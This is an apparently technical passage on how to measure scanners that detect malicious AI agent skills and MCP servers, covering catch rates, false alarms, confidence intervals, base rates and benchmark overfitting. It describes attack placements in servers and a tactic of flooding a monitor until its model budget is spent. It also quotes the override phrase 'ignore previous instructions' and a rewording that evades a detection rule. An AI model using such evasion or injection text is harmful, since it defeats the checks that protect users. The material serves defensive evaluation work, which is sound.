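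How to count a failed scan depends on what the marketplace does with the unscanned skill. If it publishes the skill anyway, the attack gets through and the failure is a miss. If it holds the skill for human review, the attack is at least stopped for the moment, but the test should then also report how many benign skills are held.

Leaving failures out is harder to defend because it assumes they happen at random, but attackers can cause them on purpose. In one OASB scenario, an attacker floods the monitor with harmless activity until it uses up its budget for language-model calls, and the real attack then goes unanalysed. A researcher who excluded unanalysed events would discard the result the scenario is designed to produce.

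### The 120-server test

In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 120 malicious MCP servers and ran two scanners on them. They made ten servers for each of twelve categories, which are defined by the part of the server that carries the attack. An MCP server can offer tools, resources (data for the agent to read) and prompts (ready-made requests that a user can select). Nine of the categories cover attacks in the description, code or output of each of these. The other three cover attacks in the server's own name and description, its launch settings and its start-up code.

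The two scanners were mcp-scan, the forerunner of Snyk Agent Scan, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, with GPT-4o as its language model. A catch counted only if the scanner identified the attack in the server. Reports of unrelated problems, such as a server giving users' input too much influence, did not count. For mcp-scan, Zhao and colleagues accepted an explicit warning that the server or one of its tools was dangerous. For AI-Infra-Guard, they examined the security level, score and list of vulnerabilities in its report.

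| Where the attack is | mcp-scan (of 10) | AI-Infra-Guard (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Server name and description | 0 | 0 |
| Launch settings | 0 | 8 |
| Start-up code | 0 | 10 |
| Tool description | 4 | 4 |
| Tool code | 0 | 7 |
| Tool output | 0 | 2 |
| Resource description | 0 | 0 |
| Resource code | 0 | 10 |
| Resource output | 0 | 7 |
| Prompt description | 0 | 5 |
| Prompt code | 0 | 10 |
| Prompt output | 0 | weak |

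In total, mcp-scan caught 4 of 120 servers (3.3%). AI-Infra-Guard caught 63 of 110 (57%) in the first eleven categories. Zhao and colleagues count prompt output among AI-Infra-Guard's weaker areas.

Most of the gap comes from what the scanners inspect. mcp-scan looks at tool descriptions and the flow of data between tools, and largely ignores the rest of the server. AI-Infra-Guard also reads the source code and configuration files, so it does well on malicious code and poorly on misleading text. The two scanners tied on tool descriptions, which mcp-scan was designed to check. So despite AI-Infra-Guard's much higher total, this test gives no reason to prefer it for detecting only poisoned tool descriptions.

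All 120 servers were malicious, so the test says nothing about false alarms. It also describes the 2025 versions of both products.

### Averaging over cases or categories

Zhao and colleagues made the same number of servers for every category, so averaging over servers and averaging over categories give the same result. In a less balanced corpus, the two averages can differ widely. Suppose there had been 100 servers with poisoned tool descriptions and ten in each other category, and mcp-scan had still caught 40% of the poisoned descriptions and nothing else. It would have caught 40 of 210 servers, or 19%, while its average over the twelve categories would have stayed at 3.3%.

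Averaging the catch rate over categories keeps one large category from dominating the result, but it gives rare kinds of attack as much weight as common ones. Neither this average nor one taken over all attacks in the corpus predicts what share of attacks a user's scanner will catch, unless the weights match how often real attackers use each method. Results by category are more useful because readers can apply their own weights.

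Some benchmarks combine catch rates and false alarms into a single score. The *AgentShield Benchmark*, which has 537 test cases, subtracts a penalty of 40 × (false-alarm rate)^1.3. One of the products it ranks, a DeBERTa model from the company Deepset, scores at least 95% in each attack category but handles only 63.1% of harmless requests correctly. Its false-alarm rate of 36.9% lowers its score by about 11 points, to 87.6. This score isn't a percentage of anything, and a different exponent would change it and perhaps the ranking.

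### How much ten or 120 cases can show

If Zhao and colleagues had generated another 120 servers in the same way, mcp-scan might have caught two of them, or seven. A confidence interval estimates how far this chance variation could move a result from the scanner's true rate. If researchers repeated a test many times with fresh samples and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

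The simplest textbook method for a 95% confidence interval takes the observed share, p, and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where n is the number of cases. This works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a scanner catches 0 of 10 cases, the method gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though the scanner might catch some cases in a larger test.

The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, avoids this problem. It includes every possible true rate P that is close enough to the observed share, where "close enough" means within 1.96 × √(P(1 − P) / n). The formula looks similar, but the margin now depends on the possible true rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't shrink to nothing when the scanner catches no attacks. Solving for P gives the two ends of the interval:

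[p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)] / (1 + z² / n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Applied to the 120-server test, the formula gives:

| Caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 120 | 3.3% | 1.3% to 8.3% |
| 63 of 110 | 57% | 48% to 66% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |

The difference between the two scanners' totals is far too large to be chance. The results for single categories are much less certain. AI-Infra-Guard caught 7 of 10 attacks in tool code and 4 of 10 in tool descriptions, but its true rate could easily be the same for both. Even a result of 0 of 10 doesn't rule out a true rate near 30%, because a scanner that catches 28% of one kind of attack will miss ten in a row about 4% of the time.

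### When cases are related

These intervals assume that the cases are independent, meaning that knowing the result on one doesn't help predict the result on another. Cases from the same template usually break this assumption, because a scanner may catch all of them or miss all of them depending on whether it has a rule that matches the template's wording.

The 120 servers are related in this way because Zhao and colleagues built them by combining ready-made parts. They note that ten tools and ten resources can make 1,046,529 different servers. But their generator had only 37 malicious parts for the eleven categories other than server name and description: 5 launch commands, 7 pieces of start-up code, 10 tools, 10 resources and 5 prompts. Those categories have 110 servers, so each malicious part appears in about three servers on average. The 30 servers with malicious prompts share five prompts.

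A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

In this formula, n is the number of cases, m is the number of cases per template, and r is the correlation between results on cases from the same template. If r is 0, the cases are independent and the effective number is n. If r is 1, the scanner gives the same result on every case from a template, so the effective number is the number of templates.

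For example, a corpus might have 500 cases, ten from each of 50 templates. If r is 0.5, the effective number is 500 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 91. For a scanner that catches 80% of the cases, the 95% interval widens from 76%–83% to 71%–87%. Adding more cases from the same templates would hardly narrow the interval, because even 100 cases per template, 5,000 in all, would raise the effective number only to about 99.

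With three servers per malicious part and the same correlation, the 120 servers are worth about 60 independent ones, and mcp-scan's interval becomes roughly 1% to 11%. The effect is much greater in a corpus with few templates. MCPTox has 1,312 cases from three templates, so even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to about 29 independent cases. (The formula is only a rough guide with so few templates.)

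Researchers rarely know r in advance. They can estimate it by checking whether the scanner tends to catch or miss cases from the same template together, but outsiders can do this only if the researchers publish the result for every case and say which template it came from.

Confidence intervals cover only sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing some cases and not others of the same kind. They don't account for wrong labels or a generous matching rule, and a larger corpus doesn't fix those. The intervals also don't show how much a scanner's verdict varies when it scans the same item twice. Zhao and colleagues say AI-Infra-Guard's results are unstable because it relies on a language model. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took around ten minutes, so repeating the whole test once would cost about $60 and take about 20 hours if the scans ran one after another.

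The formula also gives a narrow interval when the tests are not a random sample of the attacks that agents face. If ARP passes all 222 OASB tests, the Wilson interval runs from 98.3% to 100%. But OpenA2A wrote the tests itself, and many of them closely follow ARP's own rules, so the interval is not a fair estimate of ARP's catch rate.

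## False alarms and the value of a catch rate when attacks are rare

In Guo and colleagues' MalSkillBench study, the three detectors with the highest catch rates also flagged nearly every benign skill. All three were among 11 tools built for other purposes that the researchers tested, alongside scanners made for skills, to see whether they could be reused. Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector, caught 100% of the 3,944 malicious skills but also flagged all 4,000 benign ones. DataSentinel, another prompt-injection detector, caught 99.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 3,979 benign ones. SAP-DT, which looks for malicious software packages, caught 99.5% and flagged 3,858 benign ones.

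F1 doesn't expose the problem well either. Attention Tracker's F1 is 66.4%, higher than eight of the 12 skill-scanner configurations, because about half the corpus is malicious and a program that flags everything is right about half the time. Comparing the catch rate with the false-alarm rate is more revealing. A program that flagged items at random would score the same on both, so a scanner's flags carry information only if the two rates differ. Skill Security Scan, one of the skill scanners, flags 8.7% of the malicious skills and 21.5% of the benign ones, so on this corpus a skill it flags is less likely to be malicious than one it passes.

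### How a threshold sets both rates

Many scanners calculate a score, severity level or number of alerts for each item and flag those that reach a threshold. Lowering the threshold can add items to the flagged set but can't remove any, so the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both rise or stay the same. Raising it has the opposite effect.

*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to read a skill's SKILL.md and score it between 0 and 1, then tests it on 1,500 malicious and 447 benign skills. With a threshold of 0.5, the model catches 95.6% of the malicious skills and flags 3.3% of the benign ones. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 99% raises the share of benign skills flagged to 22.6%, which adds about 51 caught attacks and 86 false alarms. False alarms rise this much because the last few attacks score no higher than many benign skills.

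A threshold also can't be any finer than the score it applies to. Huang and colleagues asked four general-purpose language models, including GPT-5.5, for the probability that each skill was malicious. The answers took only 13 to 60 distinct values, so many skills had exactly the same score. The first threshold that caught 99% of the attacks also flagged between 87% and 100% of the benign skills. (Asking each model several times and averaging might have produced finer scores.)

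Researchers often summarise a scanner's performance over all thresholds with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner has an AUROC of 1. But a marketplace has to run its scanner at one threshold, and AUROC doesn't show how well the scanner performs there. GPT-5.5 has an AUROC of 0.95, yet at the threshold where it catches 99% of malicious skills, it also flags 91% of the benign ones.

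For scanners that grade their findings by severity, the threshold is the lowest grade that counts as an alarm. Yang, Ying and colleagues attributed 203 of SkillSpector's 454 missed attacks to low grades. Counting those grades as alarms would catch some of these attacks but also flag more benign skills. *SkillGate* (2026) reports results for a scanner with a stricter threshold, which had a language model added and counted only critical findings. It raised few alarms of any kind, flagging only 0.73% of benign skills and catching only 18% of the malicious files.

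### Twelve configurations on one corpus

Guo and colleagues ran every skill scanner on the same 7,944 skills. "Static" means that the scanner ran without a language model.

| Scanner | Catch rate | Benign skills flagged (of 4,000) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with language model) | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 | 15.5% |
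| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 2,542 | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 1,215 | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (static) | 35.6% | 384 | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (static) | 28.7% | 548 | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor (static) | 18.6% | 229 | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | 14.5% | 244 | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 858 | 21.5% |

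Guo and colleagues explain the pattern by what each kind of scanner looks for. Scanners that use a language model analyze the instructions and scripts together to infer what the author intended. They find many attacks but also flag benign skills that install helper programs, run shell commands or ask for access tokens. Scanners that match signatures look for explicit signs of an attack, so they rarely flag benign skills. But the harmful step in a malicious skill is often written in ordinary English as a plausible prerequisite, with no such sign. In their view, a skill is usually malicious because of how its actions relate to its advertised task, which no single line of the skill shows.

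This fits the top of the table and VirusTotal well, but it fits the middle less well. SkillScan-Security uses static rules, yet it catches 84% of attacks and flags most of the benign skills. LLM Guard uses a language model and catches fewer than half of attacks. The scanners differ in quality as well as caution, since Sentry's full version beats the language-model version of Cisco's scanner on both rates. Some of that difference may come from the underlying models, because Guo and colleagues ran Sentry's scanner on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Cisco's on GPT-5.4-mini.

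Combining scanners doesn't remove the trade-off. If either SAP-DT or DataSentinel is enough to flag a skill, the pair catches every attack but also flags every benign skill. Guo and colleagues also tested requiring three tools to agree (either Sentry's full scanner or AI-Infra-Guard, plus two of the repurposed tools). This lowered the false-alarm rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but also lowered the catch rate to about 36%.

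### From a balanced corpus to a marketplace

On MalSkillBench, 80.5% of the skills that Sentry's full scanner flags are malicious. That figure doesn't apply to a marketplace, where far fewer than half of the skills are malicious.

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 100 of them are malicious, a prevalence of 1%. If Sentry's scanner performs as it did on the benchmark, it catches 98.4% of the 100, or about 98. It also flags 23.4% of the 9,900 benign skills, or 2,319. Only 98 of the 2,417 flagged skills are malicious, so precision is about 4%.

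The general formula follows from the same steps. The malicious share of the marketplace, multiplied by the catch rate, gives the share of all skills that are both malicious and flagged. The benign share, multiplied by the false-alarm rate, gives the share that are benign and flagged. Precision is the malicious part of that total:

precision = (prevalence × catch rate) / (prevalence × catch rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

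This is Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an alarm given an attack into the chance of an attack given an alarm. Here is the result for five of the scanners:

| Scanner | Caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Precision on MalSkillBench | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry (full) | 98 | 2,319 | 80.5% | 4% |
| Cisco (with language model) | 93 | 3,626 | 71.4% | 2% |
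| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 1,535 | 84.6% | 5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 29 | 203 | 93.2% | 12% |
| VirusTotal | 22 | 10 | 99.5% | 69% |

It's easier to see what is going on if the rule is in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

For Sentry's scanner, the ratio in brackets is about 4.2. A flag is equally strong evidence on MalSkillBench and in the marketplace, but the starting odds differ. On MalSkillBench, the odds start near 1 to 1, and a flag raises them to about 4 to 1. In the marketplace, they start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to about 4 to 99.

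At 1% prevalence, a scanner's catch rate must be 99 times its false-alarm rate for half of its flags to be correct. Even a scanner that caught every attack would need a false-alarm rate no higher than about 1%. VirusTotal is the only one of the 12 scanners that reaches the required ratio. Its precision of 69% is quite uncertain because it depends on only four false alarms. The 95% Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 0.04% to 0.26%, which puts its precision between 46% and 85%.

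The 1% is an assumption, but it's probably close to the real rate. Guo and colleagues cite a count by Snyk of 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, which would be 1.9% if each payload came from a different skill. At that prevalence, Sentry's scanner would have a precision of 7.5%. The calculation also assumes that the rates measured on the benchmark hold in the marketplace, but false-alarm rates can change a lot when a scanner is run on skills from an unfamiliar source.

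Bayes' rule also gives the value of a clean result. Before any scan, a skill in this marketplace has a 1 in 100 chance of being malicious. If Sentry's scanner passes it, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,700. If VirusTotal passes it, the chance falls only to about 1 in 127, because VirusTotal misses most of the attacks. VirusTotal could truthfully advertise that over 99% of the skills it passes are safe, but that is only slightly higher than the 99% of all skills in the marketplace that are safe.

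### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied Bayes' rule to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If only one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick.

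He then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Intrusions account for 2 records in 100,000. If a detector catches all of these records and raises a false alarm on only 1 harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of them, the figure drops to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, just 2% of the alarms are real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

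He is also concerned about how people respond to false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false, though nobody had run such experiments in computer security. He also mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system while the building is in normal use, because the staff are then used to false alarms and less likely to react.

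If 1% of skills were malicious, they would be 500 times as common as Axelsson's intrusions, so a skill scanner can be useful with a much higher false-alarm rate than he required. Monitors that check an agent's activity as it runs may be closer to his case, since nearly all of that activity is harmless. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that use a record of an agent's actions to judge whether an attacker has taken control of it. One detector, with an AUROC of 0.879, raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the records contain an attack and its threshold is meant to catch 80% of attacks. If 0.1% of the records contained an attack, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

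That detector's precision also depends on which harmless records it scans. At 2% prevalence, precision is 11.7% when all the harmless records are ordinary and 3.9% when they are all hard cases that the detector tends to mistake for attacks. To interpret a precision figure, readers need to know both the prevalence and what the harmless records were.

### A test with thresholds fixed in advance

A researcher who tries many thresholds on a test set and reports the best one will make the scanner look better than it is, because the choice takes advantage of chance features of that set. *The Devil Wears Markdown* avoids this by splitting 700 skills into a development set of 560 and a test set of 140. For three scanners, the researchers chose the number of alerts that would count as a flag on the development set, and then applied it unchanged to the test set's 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.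 The other two systems in this table gave their own verdicts:

| Scanner | Rule for a flag | Caught (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner (default) | 1 or more alerts | 73 | 33 |
| YARA rules | 11 or more alerts | 73 | 49 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 6 or more alerts | 26 | 17 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with language model) | Own verdict | 68 | 40 |
| The researchers' own pipeline | Own verdict | 68 | 5 |

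The scanners that count alerts would not have separated malicious skills from benign ones well at any threshold. The YARA rules, general-purpose patterns for suspicious files, produced an average of 106 alerts on benign skills and 60 on malicious ones. The default Cisco scanner produced a median of one alert for both groups. Raising its threshold to two would have cut the false alarms to 14 or fewer, but the scanner would then have missed more than half of the attacks.

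The default Cisco scanner caught 91% of attacks here, compared with 36% in the MalSkillBench comparison, but its false alarm rate was also higher (55% against 10%). The two studies used different skills, although half of the malicious skills in the smaller corpus came from MalSkillBench. Much of the gap is probably because the smaller study counted any alert, however minor. If so, the two results describe roughly the same scanner at two different thresholds.

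The researchers' own pipeline combines pattern rules, a sandbox run and a group of language-model agents that weigh the evidence. It matched the catch rate of Cisco's scanner running with a language model, with an eighth of the false alarms. But it also used a far larger model, so the comparison doesn't show that the design is better. A second experiment is more informative because it changed only the evidence the models received. With the skill's text alone, they caught 54 attacks and raised 21 false alarms. Adding evidence from the sandbox raised the catches to 63 and cut the false alarms to 5, whereas moving a threshold can't improve both numbers at once.

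One of the remaining false alarms was a skill called research-lookup. It installs a company's software with the company's official command and uses an API key to log in to the service it needs. The pipeline's report describes the installation command as harmless and gives the sandbox evidence a risk score of 27.5, below the threshold of 35. The final verdict was still "malware", with a score of 92.

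Sixty benign skills are too few to predict how the pipeline would do in a marketplace. Five false alarms in 60 is 8.3%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 18%. At 1% prevalence, the pipeline's precision could therefore be from about 5% to 19%. Even a test with no false alarms may be too small. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* reports none on 270 benign skills, but the upper end of its interval is 1.4%. At that rate, the scanner would raise about 139 false alarms on 9,900 benign skills, and most of its flags would be wrong. The 270 skills also came from Bhardwaj's generator, so they were easy for the scanner to pass. To show a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, a test would need more than 3,800 benign items and no false alarms.

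### Checking whether the false alarms are false

Some false alarms may be real attacks mislabeled as benign. The smaller study took 200 of its 300 benign skills from a curated public list without checking them for malicious content.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in *MalTool*. They collected real tools from three public platforms and set aside 4,846 of them, from 1,147 code repositories, as a benign test set. They ran six scanners and also scored a "Combined Scanner", which flags an item if any of the six does. The Combined Scanner flagged about two-thirds of the repositories. Two of the researchers then independently read the code and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen tools that it had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any of them.

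This comes close to measuring precision directly on tools as people publish them. With 0 malicious tools in 200, the upper end of the 95% interval is 1.9%, so probably no more than about one flag in 50 was correct, unless the reviewers missed some attacks.

The Combined Scanner has the highest accuracy in the study, classifying 81% of all items correctly. But the test had 7,027 malicious tools and only 1,147 benign repositories, so a scanner could score well by flagging most items. If only 1% of items were malicious, the same scanner's accuracy would be about 35%, compared with 99% for a program that never flagged anything.

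Alerts on harmless content may also have raised some of the study's catch rates. Hu and colleagues tested malicious functions on their own and then inside real tools. Semgrep, a code scanner, caught none of the 100 standalone functions that send a user's data to an attacker, but it flagged 37% of the real tools that contained such functions. Hu and colleagues suggest that malicious code may stand out more against ordinary code, or that Semgrep may have been flagging harmless code already in the host tools. Semgrep flagged about 17% of the benign repositories, so the host tools could account for a good part of the apparent improvement.

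Manual review doesn't always settle whether a flagged skill is malicious. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), reviewers judged 131 of 359 flagged marketplace skills to be malicious and 27 to be false alarms. Another 80 were offensive or dual-use tools, such as software for security testing, and the reviewers couldn't agree on the remaining 121. The scanner's precision is 83% if only the clear false alarms count as errors, 55% if the dual-use tools count too, and 36% if the disputed skills are added.

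### When a high false-alarm rate is acceptable

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If a marketplace deletes every flagged skill automatically, Sentry's scanner would remove almost a quarter of the benign skills, which no marketplace could accept. If a flag only sends the skill to a reviewer, the same scanner could be very useful. In the marketplace of 10,000 skills, reviewers would read 2,417 skills, including 98 of the 100 attacks. That is about 25 skills for each attack, compared with 100 without a scanner.

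Huang and colleagues recommend using SkillScreen as "a triage stage rather than an alarm" when the threshold is low enough to catch 99% of attacks. They calculate that its precision at that threshold would be 34% if 10% of incoming skills were malicious and 4.5% if 1% were.

The reviewers' workload depends on the number of new skills. Guo and colleagues report that daily submissions on major platforms have risen to over 500. If 1% of 500 daily submissions were malicious, Sentry's scanner would send reviewers about 121 skills a day, of which five would be attacks. At ten minutes each (an invented figure), reviewing them would take about 20 hours a day, which a small team could manage. A marketplace could also use two scanners, immediately removing any skill that VirusTotal flags and sending the rest of Sentry's flagged skills to reviewers.

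The second stage can be another scanner instead of a person, but then both scanners have to catch an attack. Huang and colleagues point out that if a more cautious language model filters SkillScreen's flags, the combination can't catch more attacks than the cautious model does alone, which was only 43% on skills from unfamiliar sources. The second scanner may also repeat the first one's false alarms. Yang, Ying and colleagues found that different scanners often raise false alarms for similar reasons, so a skill that uses an API key for a legitimate purpose could set off both.

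An individual developer usually has no review team. If they try 20 benign skills over a year, Sentry's scanner will flag about five, and the developer has to decide whether to believe each warning. After looking into several and finding nothing, they may well install the next flagged skill without checking. If that skill is malicious, the benchmark will still count it as a catch.

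## How detectors come to fit a known corpus

A scanner can do well on one corpus and much worse on attacks from elsewhere. Statisticians call this overfitting. The scanner has adapted to details of the test items that other attacks don't share. Developers can cause this in four ways without meaning to cheat. They can write a rule for each attack the scanner missed, train a classifier on the test items or close copies of them, try many versions and keep the highest-scoring one, or write the rules and the tests from the same idea of what an attack looks like.

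### A rule for every missed attack

Suppose a scanner catches 70 of the 100 attacks in a corpus. Its developers read the 30 it missed, write a rule for each, and rerun the test. The scanner now catches all 100. If the new rules match only the wording of those 30 attacks, it will still catch only about 70% of new attacks, and the developers can't detect this by rerunning the same corpus.

A sample rule from Agent Threat Rules (ATR), an open collection of over 400 detection rules, shows how narrow a rule can be. The rule, documented on Socket's *agent-threat-rules* page, searches for the phrase "ignore previous instructions", with or without the word "all". It comes with two test sentences, and must flag the one that contains the phrase and pass the one that asks someone to ignore a typo in a previous message. But according to ATR's *Data, benchmarks, and honest limitations*, an attacker can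 get past the rules by rewording the attack as "please set aside the guidance you were given earlier".

Regression testing needs this close fit, because a test sentence can reveal a broken rule only if the rule matched it before. ATR requires at least one attack and one harmless example for every experimental rule, and at least five of each for a stable one. Exact repeats of old attacks are also worth catching, because attackers reuse code, as they did with math-calculator's reverse shell.

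Writing rules for known attacks can also protect people quickly. In May 2026, a coding agent at Microsoft proposed test cases for newly disclosed vulnerabilities, and ATR released two new rules just over two hours later. The rules matched two of the four test cases. A catch rate on those cases measures how well ATR responded to known attacks, but it's a poor guide to how ATR would do against the next vulnerability.

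### Copies in the training data

A trained classifier can classify a test item correctly because the same item was in its training data. Developers try to prevent this by testing on a different dataset, but the public datasets contain items copied from one another. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured the copying among the 13 sources of MaliciousSkillBench. Removing exact copies cut the 8,414 malicious records to 7,562, and also removing copies with only trivial formatting differences left 7,539.

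Skills copied between datasets can spoil a test that looks independent. MalSkillBench and Agent Skill Malware have different publishers, but 90 of the 124 malicious skills in Agent Skill Malware are also in MalSkillBench. A developer who trained a classifier on MalSkillBench and tested it on Agent Skill Malware would be testing it on 90 skills from its training data.

Near-copies are harder to find because two skills may share a template and differ only in their names, web addresses and file paths. Wang and colleagues replaced such details with placeholders, then compared the skills' three-word sequences, vocabulary, layout and terms for risky behaviour. They linked any two skills with a similarity score of at least 0.68 and treated each group of linked skills as a family. This produced 4,588 families, of which 3,219 contain a single skill and the largest contains 146.

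Two of the sources, SkillHarm and SkillSafetyBench, have no malicious skill in common, but 26 families contain skills from both. A search for exact copies would miss this overlap. Those families cover 42% of the distinct skills in SkillHarm and 63% of those in SkillSafetyBench. The family boundaries are approximate. A language model judged that each of the 72 within-family pairs it reviewed shared a template, but the researchers didn't measure how many related skills their method failed to link.

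### Picking the best of many versions

Developers can also overfit a corpus without reading any of it, by trying many versions of a scanner and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose they test 50 versions on 100 attacks, and every version has a true catch rate of 70% and makes its errors independently of the others. Some versions will score above 70% by luck and some below, and the developers will publish the highest score, which overstates the true catch rate.

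A simple approximation gives the score to expect from the winner:

best observed rate ≈ p + c × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true catch rate and n is the number of attacks. The square root is the typical chance error in one score, which in this example is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The largest error among the versions is likely to be c times that size. For 50 versions, c is about 2.25, so the best score is likely to be about 10 points too high, or 80%. For ten versions, c is about 1.5 and the best score is about 77%.

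A version with a true catch rate of 70% has about a 1 in 60 chance of catching 80 or more of the 100 attacks, but the chance that at least one of 50 such versions does so is better than even. A confidence interval doesn't correct for choosing the best of 50 versions, because the formula assumes that only one was tested. For 80 out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 71% to 87%, which excludes the true rate of 70%.

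Using more attacks reduces the problem. With 1,000 independent attacks, the best of 50 versions would score about 73%. Attacks built from shared templates make the problem worse because they are not independent. If the 100 attacks gave only as much information as 25 independent ones, the typical error would double and the best version would score close to 90%.

Real versions of a scanner share most of their code and tend to miss the same attacks, so their results aren't independent. If the results of any two versions had a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain from luck would halve, and the winner would score about 75%. Real versions also differ in quality, so the one with the best score is often better than the rest. Its score is still likely to be too high, because the developers chose it for a score that was partly luck.

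The usual remedy is to choose a version of the scanner on one set of attacks and report its score on another, as *The Devil Wears Markdown* did with its thresholds. This works only once, because if the developers dislike the second score, change the scanner and test it on the second set again, they are using that set to choose a version too. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and others studied how analysts can reuse held-out data without gradually fitting their conclusions to it. One of their solutions was to add a little random noise to the answers that analysts get from the data.

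### Rules and tests from the same author

In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj introduces SkillFortify, a scanner with detection patterns for 13 types of attack. He took them from reports on a wave of malicious skills in early 2026 and from MalTool. The malicious skills in his benchmark, SkillFortifyBench, also represent 13 types of attack, drawn from the same two sources and a security advisory. The scanner could therefore fit the benchmark even if he had written every pattern before generating any tests.

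On this benchmark, SkillFortify catches 250 of 270 malicious skills (92.6%) and flags none of the 270 benign ones, for an F1 of 96.15%. Twelve of the 20 misses involve deceptive names, which a scanner can't recognise without a list of legitimate skills and packages to compare them with. SkillFortify catches 246 of the 254 attacks that don't use deceptive names, or 97%.

A benchmark like this can also mislead the developer about which parts of a scanner are useful. SkillFortify has an information-flow check for attacks too spread out for any single pattern to match. It fired 44 times on the malicious skills, but always on skills that the patterns had already caught. Bhardwaj reports this as a negative result and says he can't tell whether the check or the benchmark caused it. Every skill that could have triggered the check also contained a pattern that SkillFortify already knew. A developer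 who trusted the result might remove the check, although it could be useful against attackers who avoid the known patterns.

### Three ways to split MaliciousSkillBench

Wang and colleagues used MaliciousSkillBench to measure how much a detector's score depends on familiar material. The final benchmark has 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills. They left out 34 skills with conflicting labels, including a spreadsheet skill that appeared in four AgentTrap records, two labelled malicious and two benign. The labels may differ because of the files and tasks around the skill, so a detector that reads only the skill's text could not classify all four records correctly.

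They trained several classifiers on part of the benchmark and tested them on the rest. The best one represents each SKILL.md by its words and two-word phrases, and gives less weight to those that occur in many skills. In training, it learns how strongly each word or phrase points towards a malicious or a benign label. It then adds these up into a score, and flags the skill if the score is above zero. (The technical name is a linear support vector machine on TF-IDF features.)

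There were three main ways of dividing the benchmark:

- In the **random split**, chance decides which skills go into training and which into the test.
- In the **structure-disjoint split**, all the malicious skills in a family stay together, so the test has no attacks from a family that the classifier saw in training.
- In the **source-disjoint split**, every skill from SkillHarm, SkillFortifyBench and ATR's skill corpus goes into the test, and the classifier trains only on the other sources.

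Wang and colleagues summarise the results with macro-F1. Ordinary F1 measures how well a detector finds malicious skills. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for benign skills, so it penalises detectors that flag everything. On the random split, 77% of the test skills are malicious, so a program that calls every skill malicious has an ordinary F1 of 0.870 but a macro-F1 of only 0.435.

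| Split | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,448 of 1,501 (96.5%) | 42 of 447 (9.4%) | 0.932 |
| Structure-disjoint | 1,420 of 1,501 (94.6%) | 39 of 447 (8.7%) | 0.916 |
| Source-disjoint | 802 of 839 (95.6%) | 340 of 545 (62.4%) | 0.665 |

Keeping families together when splitting the data barely changes the classifier's results, but holding out whole sources makes them much worse, almost entirely because there are more false alarms. The catch rate alone would not reveal this, since it is nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar sources. In a marketplace where 1% of skills are malicious, the classifier's precision would be about 9% at the random split's rates and 1.5% at the source-disjoint split's rates.

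The different mix of skills in the source-disjoint test doesn't explain the drop in macro-F1. Macro-F1 depends on the mix, as F1 does, but the classifier would still have scored about 0.94 on this test if it had kept its random-split rates.

A likelier explanation is that the classifier had seen very little variety among benign skills. With the three sources held out, 1,643 of the 1,690 benign skills left for training and validation came from SkillTrustBench. In the random split, the classifier trained on some of ATR's benign skills and flagged 11 of the 97 in the test. With ATR's corpus held out, it flagged 293 of 455. One of ATR's benign skills, for building software with the website company Wix, was in both tests. Its score rose from −0.36 in the random split to +0.51 in the source-disjoint one, which changed the verdict on the same text.

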